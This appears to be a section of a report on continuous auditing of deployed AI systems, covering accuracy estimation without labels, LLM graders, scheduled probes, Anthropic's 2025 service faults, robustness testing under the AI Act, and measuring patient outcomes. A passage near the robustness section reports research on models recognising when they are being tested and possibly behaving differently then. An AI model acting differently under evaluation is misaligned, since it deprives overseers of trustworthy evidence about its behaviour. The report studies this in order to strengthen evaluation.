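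Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers first adjust the accuracy estimate using labelled cases from before release. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes two common adjustments. Suppose average confidence on the labelled cases was 90% and accuracy was 84%. One method assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence, so if live confidence drops to 87%, it estimates an accuracy of 81%. The other finds the confidence level that 84% of the labelled cases exceeded and estimates accuracy as the share of live cases above that level.

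Both methods assume that confidence means the same thing after release as before, but this wasn't true of the deterioration model that Kopanitsa followed. Its later calibration slope was 0.71. If nothing else about the calibration changed, an estimated risk of 90% would then correspond to a real risk of about 83%, and average confidence would overstate the model's accuracy.

The estimate is even less useful when only the relation between inputs and answers changes. A fixed model gives the same confidence to the same inputs, so if the patients look as they did before, average confidence stays at 80% even if accuracy has fallen to 60%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* demonstrates this on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes in the data and correct answers withheld for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators that need no labels detected every change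 that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the relation. Fraudsters have good reason to cause changes that affect only the relation, by making their payments look like everyone else's.

Other research finds that these estimates tend to be too favourable. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that methods calibrated on data from the old setting rely on an overly optimistic estimate of accuracy in the new one. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which calibration worsened when the data shifted, even where accuracy partly held up.

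A better method can reduce the error considerably. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents one that adjusts confidence separately for each class, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and then averages several estimates. The researchers tested it in 6,572 settings across six image tasks, four of them medical. They trained neural networks on images from one source, applied them to distorted images or to images from other hospitals and scanners, and compared the estimated performance with the actual performance. The table shows the average error in the three classification tasks, in percentage points.

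| Measure | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases the model finds) | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision (share of flagged cases that are true) | 27.3 | 24.1 |

With an error of three points, the accuracy estimate is useful as an early warning. But a hospital cares more about sensitivity, and that estimate is off by 16 points on average, so a model that flags 70% of deteriorating patients could easily appear to flag 54% or 86%. The method also assumes that the images differ mainly in how they were taken, and that the patients and the labelling rules stay much the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without such assumptions, and they recommend labelling a small sample when shifts are severe. They also used different combinations of methods for different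 tasks, and a hospital would have to choose its combination without knowing the right answers.

Confidence can be a poor guide to the accuracy of language models too. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) tested ways of estimating how likely a reasoning model's answer is to be correct. For one model with 14 billion parameters, estimated confidence typically differed from actual accuracy by 18 to 25 percentage points.

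### Labelling a random sample

People can instead label a random sample of live cases. If the error rate is p and the hospital wants a 95% margin of m either way, the number of labels it needs is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

Measuring an error rate of 5% with a margin of one percentage point takes about 1,825 labels, or about 91 hours of work at three minutes per label. The number of labels rises with the error rate, to about 3,460 at 10%.

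Random sampling takes many draws to get enough cases from a small group. If women who have recently given birth make up 5% of the cases, a hospital needs about 36,500 random draws to get 1,825 of them. If the records show who belongs to the group, the hospital can instead draw 1,825 cases from the group and 1,825 from everyone else, for a total of 3,650 labels. To estimate the overall error rate, it must then weight each sample's error rate by that group's share of all cases. If the error rate is 15% in the group and 5% elsewhere, the overall rate is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 5% = 5.5%, whereas the unweighted average of the two samples is 10%.

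The model's confidence can also help to choose which cases to label. Suppose the model is confident about 90% of cases and unsure about the other 10%, with error rates of 2% and 32%. The overall error rate is again 5%. The estimate is most precise when each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate, so 27% of the labels should go to the unsure cases. The same one-point margin then takes about 1,145 labels instead of 1,825. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* describes a more refined version, which selects individual cases by how much they are likely to contribute to the model's total error.

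This use of confidence is much safer than the earlier one. If the confidence is misleading, the hospital labels the wrong mix of cases and gets a wider margin of error, but the weighted estimate is still unbiased because people supply the answers. Dolin and colleagues call for more work on such methods because a shortage of labels hampers every stage of their testing scheme.

Larger samples do not correct the labellers' own mistakes. If labellers mislabel 2% of cases at random, a true error rate of 5% appears as 6.8%. Labelling also works only if an expert can work out the answer now. A doctor can check a summary against the recording of a consultation, but nobody can yet know whether a borrower will repay next year.

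### Letting another model grade the answers

For a generative model, the cheapest way to get many labels is to have a second language model grade the answers. Such a grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity q₁ is the share of good answers that it accepts, and its specificity q₀ is the share of bad answers that it rejects. If θ is the true share of good answers, the grader accepts a share p of all answers:

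p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, meaning it accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If half the answers are good, it accepts 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of them. If 90% are good, it accepts 84%. With this grader, raw grades overstate the accuracy of a weak system and understate that of a strong one, so a decline from 90% to 50% would look like a decline from 84% to 60%.

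People can measure q₁ and q₀ by labelling a small set of answers that the model has also graded. Solving the equation for θ then gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the first system, this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50, the true value. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels, 10,000 times for each of 21 levels of true accuracy. Except at a few levels, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to grade conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, but the intervals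 were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals this wide are too imprecise to detect most of the declines that a hospital or company wants to find.

The human labels may also give a more precise estimate on their own than when used to correct the grader. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide, but the corrected accuracy is zero. At a true accuracy of 50%, the same formula requires about 640 labels, even with an unlimited number of graded answers. Labelling 384 answers would give the same precision without the grader. If a grader is equally good at recognising good and bad answers, it must be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can be more precise than direct labelling. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models, so newer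 models may well be good enough, and GPT-4.1-mini already was on an easier benchmark.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on the new answers as on the labelled ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when it does not. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro, and two other models graded their answers. Since the questions have known answers, Fiedler could compare the estimates with the truth. The test included a method called PPI++, which uses human labels for each model separately:

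θ = human score on labelled answers + λ × (grader's score on new answers − grader's score on labelled answers)

Suppose people accept 80% of the labelled answers, the grader accepts 86% of the same answers and 84% of the new ones, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is 80 + 0.5 × (84 − 86) = 79%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is poor, λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

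In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead.

| Method | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with the same human labels for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, with human labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw grades ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction made the error larger. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Gemma, q₀ + q₁ − 1 was only 0.09 with one grader and 0.18 with the other, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this number, so a small value magnifies every mismatch. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the better one's lead. Fiedler recommends reporting q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each model and making weaker claims when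 it is low or differs between models.

A monitoring team faces the same risk when a supplier replaces a model, since the grader may judge the new version's style differently. PPI++ can also be wrong when its labels are old. Suppose people labelled answers for the grader in the first example when the system was right 80% of the time, and its accuracy has since fallen to 50%. The grader's acceptance rate falls from 78% to 60%, and with λ = 1 the estimate is 80 + (60 − 78) = 62%, which is 12 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would be exactly right here, because only the share of good answers has changed. Since a team seldom knows whether that share or the grader's error rates have changed, it should label some fresh answers from every new version. Doing so also partly answers Vadlamani and colleagues, who ask who audits an AI model that serves as the auditor.

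### Probe questions rerun on a schedule

Fresh labels take time to collect, and a supplier can change a model overnight. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues named "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" as a difficulty. A company that uses a model over the internet can detect many such changes with probes, a fixed set of questions with known answers or clear marking rules. Software sends the probes every night and after any announced update, using the same settings each time, and records the answers, the date and the model's version number.

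Probes can detect small changes in accuracy because the questions stay the same. Suppose a system answers 450 of 500 probes correctly before an update and 430 afterwards. If these were two separate random samples, the fall from 90% to 86% would be of borderline statistical significance, with a p-value of about 5%. But if, on the same questions, 30 answers changed from right to wrong and only 10 from wrong to right, the p-value is about 0.2%. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the company should first run the probes several times on an unchanged system to learn how many answers normally change.

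Probes can detect whether the system has changed, but they can't measure how accurate it is for current users, who may now ask different questions. The company should also keep the probe questions private so that their answers don't end up in training data, as the answers to SWE-bench Verified did.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, users began reporting that answers from Anthropic's Claude models had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to faults in the infrastructure that runs the models, so insisting on a fixed model version would not have protected a customer.

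| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | 4 September |
| Wrong configuration on one type of chip | 25 August | Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors | 2 September |
| Bug in the compiler, which translates code for the chips | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | 4 and 12 September |

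At first the routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users sent at least one message that went to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more severely, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. On Google Cloud, the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

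The compiler bug had existed for months. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed the deeper bug. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so a request that failed once could succeed the next time.

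Anthropic was running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releasing changes to small groups of users first. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company admits, "we relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

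A modest set of probes would probably also have missed the first fault, the routing error, during its first 24 days. Suppose a company sends 1,000 probes, the system normally gets 10% of them wrong, and misrouting causes failures in half of the affected probes that would otherwise have succeeded. At the early rate of 0.8%, the error adds about four failures, far fewer than the normal variation between two random samples. At 16%, it adds about 70 to 80, which is easy to see.

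User reports led Anthropic to the faults. The early reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints, but by late August they were so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation. Specific examples and patterns across different uses then helped engineers separate the three causes. They were still finding affected models on 12 September, when Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

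Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also added a test for unexpected characters in answers. That test needs no labels and would have directly flagged the visible symptom of the second fault.

Seven months later, users again noticed a decline before the company's tests detected it. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported their complaints on 14 April 2026, more than a week before Anthropic explained the changes to Claude Code. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so probes that each start a new session would have missed it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. To catch faults like those of 2025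 and 2026, a company would need to run some probes in new sessions, throughout the day and on every platform it uses, and others in long conversations with pauses like those of real users.

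## Robustness to unusual and hostile inputs

Probes with fixed questions can show whether a system still handles familiar cases, but robustness concerns unfamiliar ones, such as blurred scans, half-empty patient records, oddly worded requests, and text written to mislead the model. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change.

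Calling a system "robust" therefore means little until someone names the conditions and the loss of performance they will tolerate. Let A₀ be performance under normal conditions, A(c) performance under condition c, and τ the tolerated loss. The system is robust over a set of conditions C if:

A₀ − A(c) ≤ τ for every c in C

The vendor of the hospital's deterioration model might claim that with any five of the 31 measures missing, the model still flags at least 65% of deteriorating patients, compared with 70% for complete records. The tolerance is five percentage points, but the claim also needs the 65% minimum, because a model that flags only 20% of these patients, whether or not values are missing, would stay within that tolerance. The claim covers only missing values, so testing it provides no evidence about how the model handles values in the wrong unit.

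Average accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. If a model is right for only 40% of the 1% of patients whose records lack most laboratory results, but for 90% of all other patients, its average accuracy is still 89.5%. Robustness also differs from drift, which is a change in the incoming data. A robust model can cope with drift, and a fragile model can fail on the same rare kind of record every month even when the data haven't drifted.

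Security and robustness overlap when someone designs an input to cause a mistake. Security also covers the theft of patient data, which doesn't change the model's predictions, and robustness also covers faulty sensors, which involve no attacker. A claim about hostile inputs needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows and can do.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must by law be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate level", and must stay that way "throughout their lifecycle". For accidental problems, paragraph 4 says systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve this.

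Paragraph 5 requires systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and tampering with training data or pre-trained components.

The article sets no tolerance and lists no test conditions, but it tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. But the provider largely chooses the test conditions, so a hospital may still not learn how far accuracy drops when laboratory results are missing. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike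 and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Although the duty is vague, Owotogbe and colleagues note that fines for breaching provider obligations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The phrase "throughout their lifecycle" provides the strongest legal argument for repeated testing, because a test done before release cannot show that a system still performs consistently three years later. But the article does not specify how often a provider should test.

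### Four measures of robustness

| Measure | Calculation | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance under natural corruption | Accuracy on degraded inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs | 72% ÷ 90% = 0.80 | A poor system can score well |
| Worst-group accuracy | Lowest accuracy among the chosen groups | 62% for women who have recently given birth | Depends on which groups someone chose |
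| Attack success rate | Successful attacks ÷ attempts | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% | Depends on the attacker's skill and persistence |
| Consistency | Agreement between repeated runs or rewordings | Same result in 5 of 5 runs | A system that always fails is consistent |

Auditors should report the ratio for natural corruption together with the accuracies on clean and corrupted inputs, because a less accurate system can have the higher ratio. A system that falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.90, while one that falls from 90% to 77% scores 0.86 but is still right far more often.

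*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) defines worst-group accuracy as the minimum accuracy over all groups. Choosing the groups is the difficult part. In medical imaging, for example, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) warns that a model trained and tested on a broad disease label can do well overall while systematically failing on rare subtypes. The results won't show this unless the test data record the subtype. Small groups also tend to make the measured minimum lower than the true one. If the true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups of 100 patients, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74% by chance alone.

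An attack success rate is easy to misread because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Consistency matters most for agents, because they act on their answers. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts on a set of 100 tasks. One always solves the same 80 tasks, so its user can learn which 20 to do by hand. The other has an 80% chance on every task, and would solve only about 33 of them five times in a row. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an auditor also needs to check accuracy.

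Researchers at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 tasks that required web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. Each model repeated every task five times and received five rewordings of it. In other runs, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed date formats and the names of data fields.

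Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Models that could solve a task often didn't solve it consistently. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved only slightly on the reasoning tasks and moderately in customer service, while accuracy rose much more. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and companies have since released stronger models. Even so, it is good evidence that buyers can't infer reliability from a rise in accuracy.

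Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. If a rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the ratio is still 1, so it is worth also counting how many individual answers changed.

### An update that helps most patients and harms some

Suppose the vendor retrains the deterioration model and the hospital compares both versions on the same 10,000 past patients.

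| Group | Patients | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who have recently given birth | 500 | 390 (78%) | 310 (62%) |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 7,600 (80%) | 7,980 (84%) |
| All patients | 10,000 | 7,990 (79.9%) | 8,290 (82.9%) |

Average accuracy rises by three percentage points, but accuracy for women who have recently given birth falls by 16 points, and the model is now wrong about 80 more of them. A vendor that reported only the average would call the new version an improvement. A random test set of 1,000 patients would include only about 50 of these women, so the hospital should add extra cases from small groups, as it would when labelling live cases. It should also compare each group's accuracy across versions.

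*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) reports a similar side effect from updating a health insurance prediction model after its performance had declined for one group. Retraining the model for everyone helped that group but made predictions worse for another. Using the new model only for the affected group, and the old one for everyone else, helped the first group about as much without making predictions worse for the other. The hospital could likewise keep the old version for women who have recently given birth, if their records identify them when the software calculates the score. It would then have to maintain and test two models.

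Small changes in the performance gap between groups are much harder to establish. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) ran 2,000 audits in one setting, with 1,250 cases per reporting period, to test whether they could detect a gap widening or narrowing after an update. With a margin of half a percentage point, one method of calculating uncertainty led to 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones. Another method, applied to the same data, led to 376 correct and 43 wrong. Most audits were inconclusive under either method. The paper recommends that anyone who claims an update reduced a gap should state the margin and report each group's performance. Without the group figures, a vendor could report a narrower gap that came only from making the model worse for the group it used to serve best.

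### Why live traffic is not enough

Monitoring finds a fault only after something has triggered it. For example, one backup analyser in the laboratory might write a lactate of 1.2 as "1,2", with a decimal comma, and the software might drop the comma and read 12. If this affects one request in 100,000 and the hospital makes 1,000 requests a day, it happens about once every 100 days on average. The chance that it won't happen in the first 100 days is 37%, and it would take about 300 days to have a 95% chance of happening at least once. Someone must also notice the error, and staff who review a random 1% of scores would come across one about once in 27 years.

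Random tests before release are not much better. If 3,000 of them produce no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate p at 95% confidence is still about 0.1%, the solution to (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05. At that rate, this hospital would have one failure a day. In general, if n tests produce no failures, the upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 random tests without a failure.

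The same fault would appear about once a day across 100 such hospitals, so a vendor serving all of them could detect it sooner, but only if the hospitals send the vendor their data or report the errors. Pooling does not solve the problem of attacks, because an attacker chooses the input. A harmful phrase that has never appeared in the logs may appear a thousand times the day after someone discovers it.

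Active tests avoid the wait for unusual conditions because testers create them. An engineer who feeds the software 50 number formats would find the decimal comma in minutes. To test a claim about missing data, the engineer can take 1,000 stored records and delete each of the 31 measures in turn, then every pair of measures. This makes 496 variants of each record, and a simple model can quickly calculate all 496,000 predictions. With a large language model, every test costs money, so testers have to choose the conditions more carefully.

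Active tests can't show how common a problem is, and testers may not think of every condition. Live monitoring helps with both, so each new failure it finds should become a permanent test.

Test results apply only to the version tested. The line in Claude Code's system prompt that measurably lowered quality in 2026 did not change the model, so testing only new models would have missed the problem. The tests should run again after every change to the model, prompt, data processing or connected software, even if the change does not require a new legal assessment. They should also run on a schedule, like the probe questions, to catch unannounced changes and new attacks.

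Passing a test once is also weak evidence for a system whose answers vary. Rao and colleagues give the fact that AI systems can behave differently under the same input conditions as one reason why testing needs to continue after release. If a system fails on a particular request 10% of the time, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

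### Requirements for a robustness audit

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published 44 requirements for audits that judge whether test results and other evidence support a robustness claim. The researchers call these "meta-requirements" because they set out what any robustness audit should cover but don't prescribe a method.

The researchers began with 2,890 publication records, read 606 papers in full and kept 74. They marked passages relevant to auditing, grouped similar ones and turned the groups into 43 requirements. Between July and August 2026, 128 researchers and practitioners rated each requirement from 1 to 5 and wrote 586 usable comments. Two of them pointed out that the list neglected components from outside suppliers, which led to a 44th requirement.

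Five of the requirements bear most directly on a system in use.

| Requirement | What the audit should check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reassessment | Whether a new assessment takes place at planned intervals and after important changes, failures or newly discovered attacks | 84% |
| Monitoring | What the organisation measures, how often, and what change triggers an investigation or reassessment | 81% |
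| Logging | Whether protected records show the inputs, outputs, model version, settings, alerts and failures | 84% |
| Tracking of problems | Whether each problem stays on record until someone resolves or formally accepts it, with a new test after any repair | 80% |
| External components | How a supplier's failure or change could affect the system, and how limited access weakens the conclusion | Not rated |

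These requirements depend on each other. When an alert indicates that the deterioration model is missing more patients than usual, an engineer first checks that the alert is genuine, then uses the logs to find out which version was running and what data it received. If the cause is the decimal comma, the vendor repairs the software and tests it with both number formats. The auditor then decides which earlier conclusions the fault has made unreliable. Without the logs, nobody could tell whether the model, the laboratory or the software between them had failed.

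Some respondents objected to a full reassessment after every minor change, and one warned against overburdening low-risk systems. Owotogbe and colleagues accept these objections and recommend reassessment when a change could materially affect the robustness claim. Under this recommendation, a hospital, for example, can still run its automated tests on each new version and call in an auditor when a result exceeds the tolerance or the change introduces conditions that the tests do not cover.

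The list is useful for finding gaps in an audit plan, but the survey is weak evidence that following the list makes systems safer. Agreement was between 72% and 88% for every requirement, perhaps because respondents had little reason to disagree that more checks would be good. About 40% of respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. Only 29 of the 128 had monitored robustness after release. The literature search also required terms such as "practitioner" and "interview", so it may have missed technical studies. Nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits, and they include no thresholds, so two auditors could follow them and disagree about whether the same model passes.

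### Whether test results carry over to real use

Rerunning a test is useful only if the test resembles real use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Participants used one of three language models or any other source they chose. Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those who used other sources.

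Neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted this result. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer ones may get more of the necessary information from users. But a higher benchmark score would not show that they do, and the researchers recommend testing with real users before release.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of the three main companies did better than that company's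 older ones. These figures measure how well models can identify tests when asked, not how often they notice a test unprompted or behave differently because of it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied open models, finds that a model's ability to recognise a test can be a poor guide to whether it changes its behaviour as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the test. A good result on a safety test is therefore weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested, even when nobody can show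 that this affected the result.

Developers can check how realistic their tests look to a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model remarked that it was being tested, in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, where the developer had expected more such remarks. This check can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

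Comparing test results with error rates in use is a more direct check. If a hospital's tests of a summary tool give an error rate of 5%, but doctors find errors in 12% of a large random sample of live summaries, the tests are too easy or cover the wrong cases. The hospital can then add the failed live cases to its tests. A random sample will seldom contain rare faults or new attacks, so for these the hospital has to rely on tests that it cannot fully check against real use.

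## Outcomes for people

An AI system can make few mistakes and still leave people no better off. The output of the hospital's deterioration model is a score. A nurse reads the score and decides whether to call a doctor, and the outcome is whether the patient then avoids intensive care. Wider impact covers effects beyond the system's own patients. For example, hospitals that rely on such scores might employ fewer nurses.

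A claim about outcomes is always a comparison. "The alerts prevented 150 deteriorations" means that the hospital had 150 fewer than it would have had in the same months without alerts. Nobody can observe the number without alerts, because each patient either receives treatment after an alert or doesn't. Statisticians call this unobserved result the counterfactual.

### How a useful model comes to look bad

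Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, so its precision is 30%. Staff treat all 1,000, and the treatment prevents half of the 300 deteriorations. The hospital's log then contains 150 deteriorations among the flagged patients, and an engineer who calculates precision from the log gets 15%. If the treatment had prevented every deterioration, the engineer would get 0%.

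Let r be the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate untreated, and e the share of those deteriorations that treatment prevents:

observed rate = r(1 − e)

An observed rate of 15% fits r = 30% and e = 50%, but it also fits r = 15% and e = 0, which would mean that the model has become much less accurate and its alerts help nobody. The log alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. If r = 30%, a hospital whose nurses ignore every alert would record the full 30%, so it would rank above a hospital that acts on its alerts if the two were compared by logged precision.

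A monitoring team that sees precision fall from 30% to 15% may well decide to retrain the model. The retrained model would then underestimate the risk for patients like those whom treatment had saved, putting it at 15%, and software that raises an alert at 20% would no longer flag them. Of the next 1,000 such patients, 300 would deteriorate instead of 150 because they would go untreated. A test on held-back records from the same log would not expose the problem, because 15% of such patients in those records did deteriorate. If the hospital retrained the model a year later on the untreated patients, the estimate would return to 30% and the alerts would resume.

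Engineers can add treatment as an input and use the model to estimate a patient's risk without it. The model needs examples of similar patients who went untreated, and a hospital that acts on every alert has none. When doctors do leave some patients untreated, it is usually because those patients looked less ill, often for reasons that are not in the data.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counted patients as having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, if they had organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. An infection counted as suspected if staff took a culture of body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert may prompt a cautious doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. The patient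 then meets the study's definition of sepsis, so the alert counts as correct.

### Four designs that recover the effect

| Design | Who is compared | What must hold | Main cost | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Patients or wards that chance assigns to alerts or to usual care | Alerts for one group don't change the care of the other | Thousands of patients if the outcome is rare | Some patients go without alerts that may help them |
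| Staggered introduction | Wards that have the alerts and wards still waiting, in the same months | Without alerts, both sets of wards would have changed alike | Slow, and a hospital has few wards | Waiting wards must not wait once the benefit is clear |
| Held-back group | Most patients, and a small random share whose alerts stay silent | The small group stays random and gets otherwise equal care | Wide uncertainty, permanent upkeep | Hard to defend for a treatment known to work |
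| Comparison around a threshold | Patients just above and just below the alert score | Nothing else changes at that score, and nobody can nudge scores across it | Many records, and an answer only for borderline patients | No additional patient goes without an alert, but the threshold may already be in the wrong place |

In a randomised trial with the 1,000 flagged patients, the software could show staff the alerts for 500 and silently record them for the rest. In the example, about 75 patients would deteriorate in the first group and 150 in the second, a difference of 15 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 10 to 20. The silent group also gives the model's true precision of 30%, and its records are safe to use for retraining because no alert influenced them. However, withholding the alerts would allow about 75 deteriorations that they would have prevented. An ethics committee can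 accept this risk only while doctors are unsure whether the alerts help.

Deaths are harder to study than deteriorations because they are rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group. Alerts may also change how nurses treat the comparison group, since nurses might watch all patients more closely after seeing some alerts, or have less time for patients without one. The hospital can avoid much of this by randomising whole wards, but patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the trial needs about three times as many patients (1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98).

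A staggered introduction suits a hospital that has already decided to use the system. Suppose Ward A gets the alerts in spring, and its deterioration rate falls from 30% to 18%. Over the same period, the rate on Ward B, which is still waiting for the alerts, falls from 30% to 26% because the hospital has hired more nurses. The better estimate of the alerts' effect is therefore 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points. The hospital should draw the order of the wards by lot, since managers might otherwise start with the best-run ward. Nahass and colleagues associated automatic calls to the rapid response team with fewer deaths, and a staggered introduction could have tested whether the calls caused the decline. Once every ward has the alerts, the hospital can't use this design to detect a later loss of benefit.

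A held-back group is the natural design for continuous auditing because it can run for as long as the system does, but a small group gives imprecise results. If the hospital silences alerts for 5% of 1,000 flagged patients, it has only 50 people to compare with, and a measured deterioration rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Silencing the alerts would also be hard to explain to the family of one of those patients. A less troubling version holds back an update instead of the whole system, so that a random 5% of patients stay on the previous model for a few months. Nobody loses protection they already had, and the hospital learns whether the update helped, though not whether either version is better than having no system.

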